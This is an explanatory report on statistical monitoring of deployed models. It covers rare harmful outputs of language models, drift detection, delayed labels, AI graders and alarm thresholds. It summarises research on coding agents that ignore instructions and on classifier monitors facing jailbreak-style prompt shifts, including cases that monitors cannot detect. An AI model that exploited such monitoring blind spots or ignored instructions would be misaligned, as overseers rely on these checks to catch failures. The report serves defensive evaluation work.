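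Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four Anthropic models that are now old. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

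A factor of ten is a wide margin, but an estimate that rough is still useful here because the alternative is often to assume that the risk is zero. The tests were easier than real use in two ways. For most of them, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which takes much less work than sampling and grading whole answers. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, whereas real users change what they ask.

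In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models, sampled 10,000 answers to each, and graded whole answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most likely answer, but over 10,000 attempts it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. It at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 attempts per request it had done so for more. A company that compared the two using only a few attempts per request could therefore pick the one that fails on more requests at scale.

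Small changes in wording mattered too. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Qwen2.5-7B's probability of a harmful answer rose from 0.02% to 45% in the worst version. A failure rate for one fixed wording is therefore a poor guide to what users will experience. The researchers could predict the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests from the other 30%, but both parts contained versions of the same requests, so this did not test prediction on new subjects.

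### Measuring failures in live traffic

A failure rate from a test set depends on which queries the testers chose, so only a sample of real use shows how often users encounter failures. *Wink* (2026) sampled real use of coding agents, which are language models that write and run software. It used classifiers built from language models to check 10% of a day's traffic, or about 8,000 sessions. About 29% of sessions contained misbehavior, most often ignored instructions or failed attempts to use a tool. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 had problems following instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it had endless loops and tool failures more often.

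A sample of 8,000 is ample for everyday failures like these but much too small for severe ones. If a day's sample contained no severe failures, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 2,700 under the 3/n rule. With about 80,000 sessions a day, that rate would mean 30 severe failures every day.

Automated grading also becomes less reliable as failures become rarer. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000, and a classifier catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Among 100,000 answers it will flag about 110, of which only ten are real failures, so the measured rate is 11 times the true rate. People can remove the false alarms by checking the 110 flagged answers, which is quick. Finding failures that a classifier misses is much harder, because they are scattered among all the answers it did not flag.

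### Searching for failures without distorting the rate

Reviewers find more failures when they look where failures are likely, such as among answers that a classifier flagged or users complained about. The failure rate in such a sample is higher than the rate in real use. To estimate the real rate, reviewers have to weight each case by the number of cases it represents.

Suppose a service has a million conversations and a classifier flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 flagged conversations and find 50 severe failures. They also check 500 of the 990,000 others and find none. The raw failure rate is 50 out of 1,000 reviewed conversations, or 5%. But each flagged conversation they checked represents 20 flagged conversations, so the 50 failures represent about 1,000 in the whole service, a rate of 0.1%.

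The estimate is uncertain because each unflagged conversation they checked represents 1,980. A single failure among them would have tripled the total. Even though they found none, the 3/n rule allows a failure rate of up to 0.6% among unflagged conversations, which would add about 5,900 failures. Targeted review is a good way to find failures to fix, but a team also needs a large random sample of unflagged cases to estimate the failure rate. If it tracks only the raw count, the model will appear to get worse when the classifier improves and catches more failures.

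Angell and colleagues use the same kind of reweighting to reduce the cost of estimating a rare failure. They change the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, and then sample from this altered version. Each harmful answer x counts with the weight

probability of x from the original model / probability of x from the altered model

A harmful answer that is 200 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as 1/200 of a failure, and a harmless answer counts as zero. The average over all samples is an unbiased estimate of the original model's failure rate. These estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

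The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will miss some of them. If it produces one only very rarely, that answer gets a huge weight when it appears, and the estimate jumps. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, so a company that rents a model through a provider's servers can't use it. Such a company can still reweight its own reviews, as in the example of the million conversations, if it records how likely each case was to be selected.

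## When the true outcomes are late, missing or changed by the model

The monitors described so far mostly rely on every case soon getting a correct label. But labels can arrive late, exist for only some cases, or record outcomes that people changed by acting on the forecasts. Late labels delay the comparison between forecasts and outcomes, while missing labels and changed outcomes can make a model look better or worse than it is, however long the team waits.

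### Late labels

A bank often learns that a card payment was fraudulent only days or weeks later, when the customer reports it. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period". It can last months or years for insurance claims and years for some clinical predictions.

No label from after a change can arrive before the label delay has passed, so an alarm that relies on labels takes at least that long. The average time is

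time to alarm = label delay + detection delay with immediate labels

The invented clinic from the earlier sections sees 20 patients a day, and its event rate falls from 10% to 5%. If the team accepts an average of one false alarm per 10,000 patients, the formula for detection delay gives ln(10,000) / 0.0167, or about 550 patients, who take 28 days to arrive. If the forecasts cover the next 90 days, as the veterans' risk score's do, the alarm comes after about 118 days. By then the clinic has made about 2,360 wrong forecasts. A clinic ten times as large would see enough patients in three days but still wait 93 days for the alarm.

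*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested how label delays affect an alarm for falling precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. With immediate labels, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it sounded several steps later, and with a one-month delay, it never sounded. However, the simulation lasted only 20 steps and a month took 18 of them, so the last result mostly reflects the simulation's short length.

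Labels can also arrive at different speeds. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) gives fraud as an example. Customers report only fraudulent payments, so a recent payment without a complaint may be genuine or a fraud not yet reported. Suppose 1% of payments are fraudulent and reports arrive evenly over the 60 days after each purchase. Among payments from the past 30 days, customers will have reported only a quarter of the frauds. Their fraud rate will appear to be 0.25%, and a well-calibrated model will seem to overestimate fraud fourfold.

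The simplest remedy is to score only payments old enough that nearly all fraud reports have arrived. Solozobov notes that payment companies commonly use observation windows of 120 days or more. A team that needs a faster warning can track the rate of fraud reported within, say, seven days of purchase and compare it with the same rate in earlier months. This works as long as customers report fraud as quickly as they used to.

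### Labels for only some cases

A bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid. If its model starts to overestimate the risk of good borrowers and the bank turns them away, it will have no repayment data from them with which to detect the mistake.

Selection can also distort the labels that do exist. In an invented example, 1,000 loan applicants each have a forecast default risk of 8%, and 80 of them would default if given a loan. Loan officers interview everyone and turn down 200, including 40 of those 80. Of the 800 who get a loan, 40 default, or 5%. The forecasts were right for the full group of applicants but look three percentage points too high when checked against borrowers alone. If the bank later drops the interviews, the default rate will rise to 8%, and a monitor may raise an alarm even though the model is as good as before.

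Fraud teams face a similar problem because investigators quickly check the payments the model flags, while labels for most other payments come later from customers. The earliest labels therefore come mainly from payments with high scores, and the fraud rate among them is a poor guide to the rate among other payments.

As with targeted review in the previous section, the remedy is to label a weighted random sample of the cases that would otherwise have no label. A fraud team can do this cheaply, but a bank would have to lend to some applicants it expects to default, so it has to decide how much that information is worth.

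### Outcomes changed by the prediction

A correct sepsis warning can prevent the outcome it predicts. If doctors respond with antibiotics and the patient doesn't develop sepsis, the record shows a high predicted risk and no sepsis, just as it would if the warning had been wrong.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call this the problem of confounding medical interventions. Their example is TREWS, a hospital warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care alone. Earlier studies found that its alerts made doctors more likely to order antibiotics, and to order them sooner, and that the system reduced in-hospital deaths.

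Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 40% risk of septic shock, so 40 would develop it under standard care. Doctors treat all 100, the treatment prevents three quarters of the cases, and ten patients go into shock. Now suppose a second model gives the same forecast to 100 patients whose true risk is 10%, the treatment does nothing, and ten patients again go into shock. The records are identical, so no test that uses only them can distinguish the first model, which is accurate, from the second, which overestimates risk fourfold. A model retrained on these records could also assign low risk to the patients who most need treatment.

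### Why monitoring only untreated patients can mislead

Leaving out patients who received extra treatment keeps only those who got the standard care that the model's forecasts assume. The remaining patients are mostly low-risk, because doctors mostly give extra treatment to patients with high forecasts. The makeup of this group also changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less.

In another invented example, half of the patients have a 5% risk of shock and half have a 40% risk. The model estimates both risks correctly and predicts "no shock" for any risk below 50%, so it is wrong about 5% of the first half and 40% of the second. While doctors ignore the forecasts and treat patients at random, the error rate among untreated patients is 22.5%. Later, doctors trust the model and treat nine in ten of the high-risk patients and none of the others. The untreated group now has ten low-risk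 patients for every high-risk one, and its error rate falls to 8.2%. The model seems to have improved, although it hasn't changed. If doctors then lose trust in it, the error rate rises again and may cause a false alarm.

Statisticians sometimes correct for this with the same kind of weighting, so that an untreated patient who had only a 1 in 10 chance of going untreated counts as ten patients. Feng and colleagues doubt this would work here, because hospitals don't know those chances exactly and can't easily predict how trust will change. When almost every high-risk patient receives treatment, the few who don't would also have very large weights.

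They recommend checking calibration at each level of forecast instead. In the example, the event occurs in 5% of untreated patients with a 5% forecast and 40% of those with a 40% forecast. The doctors' trust in the model changes how many untreated patients there are at each level, but not their event rate. This approach is valid if either of two conditions holds.

The first is conditional exchangeability. Among patients with the same forecast, treated and untreated patients must have the same risk that they would have under standard care. This is true if doctors decide whom to treat by the forecast alone. If they also consider recorded facts such as age, the team can compare patients with the same forecast and age. The condition fails if doctors respond to something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

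The other condition, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use unrecorded information as long as it distorts the untreated group's risk by the same amount throughout. Suppose patients with a 40% forecast really have a 40% risk, but doctors treat the sickest of them, so the untreated ones have a 30% risk. If the untreated patients' risk later falls to 20% and the gap is still ten points, the risk for all patients with this forecast must have fallen to 30%. The monitor can therefore detect a change in calibration but can't establish whether the forecasts were right to begin with. It also has to measure the change in percentage points, because a gap that is constant in points is not constant in log-odds.

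Doctors can meet this second condition by treating everyone who has a certain unrecorded test result and using the forecast only to decide whom else to treat, as long as the effect of that result on risk stays the same. A hospital would find this hard to verify because the result is missing from its records.

### Trust, delay and retraining in the simulations

Feng and colleagues designed a CUSUM chart for this setting. It estimates the model's initial performance from a first group of patients and sets its limits by simulation. The target false alarm rate was 10%. The actual rate was too high when the first group was small but approached 10% as the group grew, even though the doctors' treatment habits changed halfway through.

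How much doctors' trust in the model delayed detection depended on which patients' risk changed. The simulated doctors either ignored the forecasts, treated patients at a rate equal to the forecast risk, or trusted the model too much, treating nearly everyone with a forecast risk above 50% and nearly no one below. When risk changed most for both the lowest-risk and the highest-risk patients, trust made little difference to the delay. When it changed most for high-risk patients, more trust made the delay substantially longer, because doctors had treated most of the patients whose outcomes could have revealed the problem. A hospital that relies heavily on its model may therefore be slow to discover that the model is performing poorly for high-risk patients.

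Retraining also delayed alarms. These tests compared a fixed model with one that kept learning from new patients after the relation between patients' features and their outcomes suddenly weakened by 80% or 50%. After the larger change, retraining delayed the median alarm by 80 patients. After the smaller one, fewer than half of the runs with retraining raised an alarm, because the model often recovered before the chart had accumulated enough evidence to raise one. A missing alarm is a good sign when the model has recovered, although some patients still received poor forecasts before then.

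A retrained model can also drift when its environment doesn't change. In a stable setting, continually retrained logistic regression triggered alarms in close to 10% of runs, the intended rate. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, triggered them in 19% of runs, even though the researchers recalibrated each new version. The extra alarms were partly justified, because the trees did not stay perfectly calibrated. For any retrained model, the team has to use different patients for retraining and monitoring, because otherwise past outcomes influence the forecasts that the chart is checking.

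In a further test, the researchers let the selection bias change over time. Doctors began to rely more on an unrecorded risk factor just as the model's performance changed, which partly hid the change and cut the chance of detecting it by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider such exact timing unlikely, but doctors who notice that a model is failing might well start to rely more on their own judgment.

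Where passive monitoring is too weak, they suggest withholding the model's recommendations from some randomly chosen patients, if that is ethical. This would show what happens to high-risk patients when the model does not influence their care. It would be hard to justify for a sepsis warning that saves lives.

### Nausea after surgery during COVID-19

Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a random forest on data from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery. Drugs called antiemetics can prevent these, so the researchers counted patients who had received at least two of the drugs as treated and monitored the others.

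The first 200 patients set the baseline, and monitoring began in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. The alarm for the fixed model came in late 2020, after the chart had been climbing since May. The researchers suggest three possible causes: the anesthesia department had changed how it gave antiemetics, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health.

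The change in antiemetic use makes the alarm harder to interpret. The analysis assumed that treated and untreated patients with the same forecast had the same underlying risk. If the new policy changed which patients received a second drug, that assumption may have failed, and the alarm could partly reflect the policy. The researchers recommend that a hospital team look for the cause before deciding what to do.

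They also retrained the model after every ten patients, using 40% of the data for retraining and 60% for monitoring. Its AUC had dropped to 0.59 early in the pandemic and recovered to 0.63, and the chart showed no change in calibration. But because only 60% of the data went to monitoring, it took until October 2020 to collect the 200 baseline patients, and the baseline already included months of the pandemic. The result doesn't establish that retraining would have prevented the earlier alarm.

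The method assumes that outcomes are known immediately, which is reasonable for nausea after surgery. It is not enough on its own when outcomes are late as well as changed by the model.

### Changes in inputs and scores

While labels are missing, a team can monitor the model's inputs and scores, which are available immediately. This assumes that harmful changes will alter the inputs or scores and that harmless ones usually won't. But a harmful change can go undetected if the inputs stay the same while their relation to the outcome changes, as happened when heart surgery improved. Fraudsters can cause this deliberately by making their payments look genuine.

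Solozobov tested this on about 590,000 online transactions with artificial changes and blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of input and score measures detected every change that affected the inputs. It detected none that affected only the relation between inputs and fraud, and no method that uses only inputs could have detected them.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor on the scores of four classifiers that flag harmful prompts to language models. The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a sample from the start, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. In 800 test streams, harmless prompts gave way to a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to bypass safety rules. In 86.8% of the streams, the monitor raised an alarm only after the change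 and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With the 100-score window, the mean delay was 39.7 prompts. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on every changed stream, so all the failures were false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

Leong says that the test measures how well changes in scores are detected, not losses in accuracy, because the new prompts were mostly harmful and the original ones harmless. If harmful prompts suddenly became more common, a classifier that correctly gave them high scores would still set off the alarm.

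Harmless variety in the inputs can also trigger the alarm. When Leong tested one classifier on a realistic mixture of harmless prompts, including code, creative writing and long conversations, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit using a representative sample of that traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A team should therefore set its alarm limit using a sample of the traffic its model will receive.

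Inputs may be more useful for deciding when to buy labels than for raising alarms. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies a team that can afford to label only a fraction b of cases while all is well. If it decides when to label using past labels alone, its worst-case delay is at least about

ln(A) / h + 1 / b

where A sets how strictly the team limits false alarms and h is the average evidence per label. For example, suppose the acceptable error rate is 10%, the real rate rises to 20%, A is 1,000 and the team labels one case in 200. The evidence takes about 156 cases even if the team labels every case once it becomes suspicious, and waiting for the next label can take another 200. If the harmful change also makes the inputs look unusual, they can trigger labeling at once and save those 200 cases. Cao proves this for an idealized model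 and adds a schedule of routine labels for changes that leave the inputs alone.

### Estimating errors without labels

Some software estimates accuracy from the model's own probabilities. If a calibrated model is 90% confident on average, about 90% of its answers should be right. The method assumes the model is still calibrated, which is what a calibration monitor is supposed to check. If the true accuracy falls to 70% while confidence stays at 90%, the software still reports 90%.

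Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a second model to estimate the first one's errors. Their method adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test of whether harm exceeds a tolerance:

1. Train the second model on labeled cases to predict how large the first model's error will be.
2. On other labeled cases, choose a cutoff for the predicted error so that most of the cases above it really do have large errors.
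3. After launch, track the share of cases above the cutoff, subtract the share that were wrongly above it in the labeled data, and calculate a lower bound that is valid at every look.
4. Raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the launch level plus the tolerance, with an allowance for sampling error.

The second model can be inaccurate as long as it separates most large errors from small ones. In the tests on tabular data, it explained less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Across thousands of artificial shifts, the method still caught 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors caught 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

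The method did less well on natural changes. The researchers trained models on 2014 census data to predict incomes in each US state and Puerto Rico, then applied each model to the other places and to later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, while the simpler version caught 1%. Only 1.9% of the method's alarms were false, so an alarm is good evidence of a problem, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the model still performs well.

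The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases wrongly placed above the cutoff do not become more common after launch. This was true in only about half of the experiments, although the excess in the others was often below one percentage point, which a tolerance of a few points would mostly absorb. The excess could be larger if, for example, the second model has learned that dark photographs cause errors and winter brings many more photographs that are dark but still easy to classify. The alarm could then sound although accuracy has not changed. The method also can't detect a change that leaves the inputs the same, because the second model's estimates depend only on the inputs.

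### AI graders corrected with human labels

For language models, an AI grader can provide labels within seconds, but it makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple correction that uses a small sample graded by both people and the AI:

corrected error rate = AI's rate on all answers + (human rate − AI's rate) on the shared sample

If the AI marks 12% of all answers as wrong, but on the sample that people also marked it marks 11% as wrong and people mark 16%, the corrected rate is 12% plus the 5-point difference, or 17%.

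*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds this correction to Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. In an experiment with a small language model, each step provided one answer with a true label and 15 with AI labels. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error passed the tolerance at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better graders led to earlier alarms, on average at about step 450 with GPT-4.1 and about step 509 with the weakest grader.

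This correction works even with a poor grader, but the human-checked answers must be a random sample of current use. A correction measured at launch can fail badly later. For example, the invented judge from the section on calibration accepts 87.5% of answers at launch, when 90% are right, so the team adds 2.5 points. If the share of right answers later falls to 40%, the judge accepts 50%, and the old correction gives an estimate of 52.5%.

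The formula from that section, which uses the judge's two error rates, would still give 40%. Lee and colleagues prove that it stays unbiased when the mix of right and wrong answers changes, if the judge's error rates are known and don't change. A team could then reuse one human-checked sample for a long time.

That condition can fail when the monitored model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, scores judges by the share of right answers they accept plus the share of wrong answers they reject, minus 1. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler compared two models using the same judge error rates for both, the corrected result could rank the less accurate model higher with high confidence.

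The formula divides by the judge's score, so a low score magnifies any mismatch. At a score of 0.09, an error of one percentage point becomes 11 points. A team that replaces its model or its judge therefore needs a new human-checked sample. If the judge then scores close to 0, the team needs a better judge or more human labels.

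## Setting thresholds before the model is launched

Every monitor described so far needs settings that statistics alone cannot determine. Someone has to decide how much worse the model may become, how strong the evidence must be before anyone acts, and what people must then do. A single threshold on a dashboard combines these decisions, so after an alarm nobody can tell which of them was wrong.

### Tolerance, evidence limit and trigger

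The tolerance is how much worsening the team decides in advance to accept without acting. It applies to the model's true performance, which nobody can observe directly. The evidence limit is how strong the evidence must be that the true worsening exceeds the tolerance. For example, a team might require a score of 20 on an e-process, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%. The trigger is the response the team must make once the evidence reaches that limit.

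For example, a hospital might set the following rule for a surgical risk model. The forecasts may overestimate the death rate by up to three percentage points (the tolerance). The hospital acts when the evidence of a larger error reaches a score of 20 (the evidence limit). The head of surgery must then remove the forecasts from doctors' screens within two working days and keep them off until a statistician reports the cause (the trigger).

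The tolerance should be based on the decisions the model informs. Suppose doctors give a drug when a patient's forecast reaches 20%, but consider either choice reasonable for patients whose true risk lies between 17% and 23%. An error of up to three points then wouldn't lead them to a choice they consider unreasonable, so three points is a defensible tolerance for forecasts near 20%, however much data is collected.

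With more data, a smaller measured error is strong evidence that the real error exceeds the three-point tolerance. If the event rate is 10% and the window contains 100 patients, the hospital would need to measure an error of about eight points to be 95% sure of this from a single check. With 1,000 patients, 4.6 points would be enough. If the hospital instead raised an alarm whenever the measured error passed three points, a model whose real error was exactly three points would trigger it about half the time in either window.

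The team also has to decide whether to require evidence that a model is acceptable before using it. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test doesn't require this, and treats a model as acceptable until the lower bound on its error exceeds the tolerance. A more cautious team can use the model only while an upper bound on its error stays below the tolerance. Suppose a clinic accepts at most one dangerous dosing error in 1,000 prescriptions. Under the first rule, the clinic uses the model from day one until the observed errors show that the rate is higher. Under the second, it first needs about 3,000 prescriptions without a dangerous error, which it could collect in a trial where a pharmacist checks every dose. The second rule costs more and can halt a good model when labels run short, so it makes most sense for irreversible failures.

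### Absolute limits, relative limits and the moving baseline

A team can set an absolute limit, such as 80% accuracy, or a relative one, at a fixed distance from the model's performance at launch. A relative limit won't flag a model that was bad from the start and stays that way, but an absolute limit can be slow to catch a decline in a good model. If a model starts at 95% accuracy, a limit of 80% lets it lose 15 percentage points before anyone has to act.

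Another version of Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm when the error exceeds its launch level by a chosen proportion instead of a fixed amount. The difference matters most for rare errors. If the error rate is 1% at launch, a tolerance of five percentage points allows it to reach 6%, while a proportional tolerance of 50% allows only 1.5%. For a model that starts with an error rate of 30%, the same 50% would allow 45%, which few users would accept.

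Relative limits can miss a gradual decline if the team resets the baseline at every update. In a hypothetical example, a model has an error rate of 10% at launch and a tolerance of two percentage points. The team retrains it every year, and each version is 1.5 points worse than the last. No version crosses its limit when compared with the previous one, but after four updates the error rate is 16%. Measured against the original baseline, the second update would have crossed the 12% limit, with an error rate of 13%.

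The simplest protection is to use two limits, one relative to the current version and a fixed ceiling that updates cannot change. Cases can become so much harder that even the best possible model would cross the ceiling. To check for this, a team can keep the original model and run it on the new cases. If the original now gets 16% wrong, as the current version does, the updates are probably not to blame. If it still gets only 10% wrong, the updates are to blame. Either way, users get wrong answers 16% of the time, so the team should still decide whether to keep using the model when it crosses the ceiling.

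### Choosing a limit by its costs

A team can settle the trade-off between false alarms and detection delay by estimating what each setting of the evidence limit would cost in a year:

yearly cost = false alarms × cost of each + drifts × weeks of delay × cost per week

In the invented example below, a false alarm costs 20 units, and drift occurs once a year. The last two columns give the yearly cost if each week of undetected drift costs 10 and 40 units, respectively.

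| Setting | False alarms a year | Delay | Yearly cost at 10 a week | Yearly cost at 40 a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4 | 2 weeks | 100 | 160 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 6 weeks | 70 | 250 |
| Strict | 0.05 | 12 weeks | 121 | 481 |

The middle setting is cheapest at 10 units a week, and the sensitive setting is cheapest at 40. The strict setting has the fewest false alarms but isn't the cheapest in either case.

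The team needs only a rough estimate of the weekly cost of drift, because the middle setting has the lowest cost whenever that figure is between 1.5 and 17.5 units. The only hard judgment is whether a week of wrong forecasts is worse than 17.5 units, or about nine tenths of a false alarm. Doctors may find that comparison easier than putting a price on harm to patients. The best setting also depends on how often drift occurs. If a week of drift costs 10 units, the sensitive setting has the lowest cost when drift occurs more than 1.75 times a year, and the strict setting does when drift occurs less than about once in seven years.

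A team that leaves severe drifts out of its calculation because they are unlikely will set its limit too high. If one drift in 100 did 5,000 units of harm a week, for example, it would add 50 units to the average weekly harm, and the sensitive setting would be better by a wide margin.

The calculation also assumes that people respond equally well to every alarm. With the sensitive setting, four alarms in five are false, compared with one in three for the middle setting and about one in 20 for the strict one. Staff who have investigated many false alarms may be slow to believe a real one. The sensitive setting is 90 units cheaper than the middle one, but each week of delay adds 40 units, so a further delay of just over two weeks in acting on the real alarm would cancel that advantage.

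A team can estimate the false alarm rates and detection delays by replaying old data or by simulation. How much each matters is a judgment that depends on who makes it. The model's developers often have to investigate the false alarms, but drift harms patients or borrowers, so developers who choose the threshold alone have a reason to set it high.

### The Basel rule for banks

Banking has a threshold rule with exact numbers and stated consequences. It applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to absorb trading losses. The current text, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, took effect in January 2023. Each day the bank compares its trading loss with the 99% value at risk (VaR) its model forecast. It counts how many times the loss exceeded the VaR in the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct model should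 average 2.5 of these exceedances.

The count places the bank in one of three zones, and the zone determines the multiplier the bank applies to its model's capital figure.

| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

If the model's figure is $100 million, the bank needs $150 million in the green zone, $170 million after five exceedances and $200 million in the red zone. In the amber zone, the supervisor hears the bank's explanation and then generally follows the table. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or bans the model. Some guides, such as Acadifi's *How does VaR backtesting work under Basel*, give multipliers of 3.0 to 4.0 from an older version of the rule.

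The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error probabilities on which these zones are based. A model's coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within its forecast, so a correct 99% VaR model has a coverage of 99%. The table shows how often models with different coverage would fall in each zone, assuming that exceedances on different days are independent.

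| Real coverage | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A correct model has about a one in nine chance of leaving the green zone in a given year. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many exceedances as it should, yet it stays in the green zone 44% of the time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision rejected a single threshold because a limit of five exceedances would flag too many correct models, while a limit of ten would miss 78% of models with 97% coverage.

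The amber zone starts at the lowest number of exceedances for which a correct model has at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer. The red zone starts where that chance reaches 99.99%. The same rule gives limits for other windows. With 500 days, amber would start at nine exceedances and red at 15. A correct model would then leave the green zone 6.7% of the time instead of 10.8%, and a model with 98% coverage would stay in it about 33% of the time instead of 44%. The longer window makes both errors rarer, but the bank needs two years to fill it.

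The multipliers are meant to correct the error that the count implies. Five exceedances in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If losses follow a normal distribution, the 99% VaR is about 13% higher than the 98% VaR, and the multiplier rises by the same proportion, from 1.50 to 1.70. Ten exceedances suggest 96% coverage, which requires a 33% increase under the same assumption, and the multiplier rises by 33%, from 1.50 to 2.00. But if losses follow the heavy-tailed distribution that Oestmann and Dickhaus simulated, a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, five exceedances would require an increase of about 22%. The committee accepts that heavy tails may require larger increases than the normal calculation gives.

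These error rates apply to one window, but banks repeat the count. The US rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires them to count once a quarter. Even if a bank with a correct model counted only once a year, it would have a 68% chance of at least one amber result in ten years, but only about a 0.3% chance of a red one. An amber result requires weaker evidence than a red one and triggers a milder response, which makes its frequent false alarms easier to defend.

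Several details make the count harder to manipulate. The bank counts exceedances once with its actual trading results and once with the results it would have had if it had kept the previous day's positions, and uses the higher count. It leaves fees out of both, because steady fee income could mask losses that the model failed to predict. A day with a missing forecast or result counts as an exceedance, so a bank can't lower its count by losing data. The bank also has to explain every exceedance in writing.

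A bank can ask to have an exceedance disregarded if the loss comes from a risk that the rules treat as impossible to model and the bank already holds separate capital for that risk exceeding the whole loss. The supervisor can still object. Suppose a trading desk loses €1.5 million on a day when its VaR was €1 million, and the bank holds €0.8 million of separate capital for the risk that caused the loss. The exceedance still counts, because that capital covers the €0.5 million by which the loss exceeded the forecast but not the full €1.5 million.

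Individual trading desks face another limit. If a desk has more than 12 exceedances of its 99% VaR in a year, or 30 of its 97.5% VaR, the bank must calculate that desk's capital with a standard formula instead of the model. A second test compares the desk's daily profits and losses according to the risk model with those from the bank's own pricing systems. The desk is in the green zone if the rank correlation between the two is above 0.80 and the largest difference between their distributions is below 0.09. It is in the red zone if the correlation is below 0.70 or the largest difference is above 0.12.

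A desk in the red zone of this second test loses the right to use its model. It regains that right only when it reaches the green zone, not just amber, and has stayed within the exceedance limits for the past 12 months. Setting a stricter limit for returning than for leaving keeps a borderline desk from switching back and forth, and teams that withdraw other kinds of model could do the same.

The main weakness of the bank-wide count is that, like VaR itself, it does not measure how far a loss exceeds the forecast. The capital calculation now uses expected shortfall, but the count that determines the multiplier does not. The rule also requires prompt, mostly unambiguous labels, which are available daily in trading but not in many other fields.

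### Missing baselines in other fields

People who monitor AI systems describe a much less settled practice. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held three workshops with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' remarks with a review of 87 papers and lists setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap.

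Participants asked whether anyone had established a baseline. They also wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review. One said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

The evidence is anonymous remarks, and the passage about baselines relies on a few of them. They show that practitioners see a problem, but not how many organizations have it. Rao and colleagues also propose no thresholds of their own. They report that suitable metrics differ between uses and that many teams lack reliable labels, so a universal threshold would be hard to justify. NIST's *New Report*, a summary published with the document, lists two related open questions: how often to monitor, and whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk.

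A missing baseline is difficult to replace later. A team can still measure launch performance afterwards if it kept the launch version and a labeled sample of early cases. A company that rents a language model may not be able to do this, because the provider may have changed or retired the original version. In that case, the company can set an absolute limit but cannot measure how far the model has declined since launch.

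### Should thresholds be fixed in advance?

The main reason to fix thresholds before launch is to stop people from changing them after seeing the results. A model's developers usually want to keep it, and after an alarm they can argue that the limit was too strict. For example, if a team tracks five independent metrics that each have an 80% chance of revealing a real fault, all five will reveal it only 33% of the time. In the other 67% of cases, at least one metric still looks fine, and a team that chooses its main metric afterwards can choose that one. Real metrics overlap, which makes this less likely, but it can still happen.

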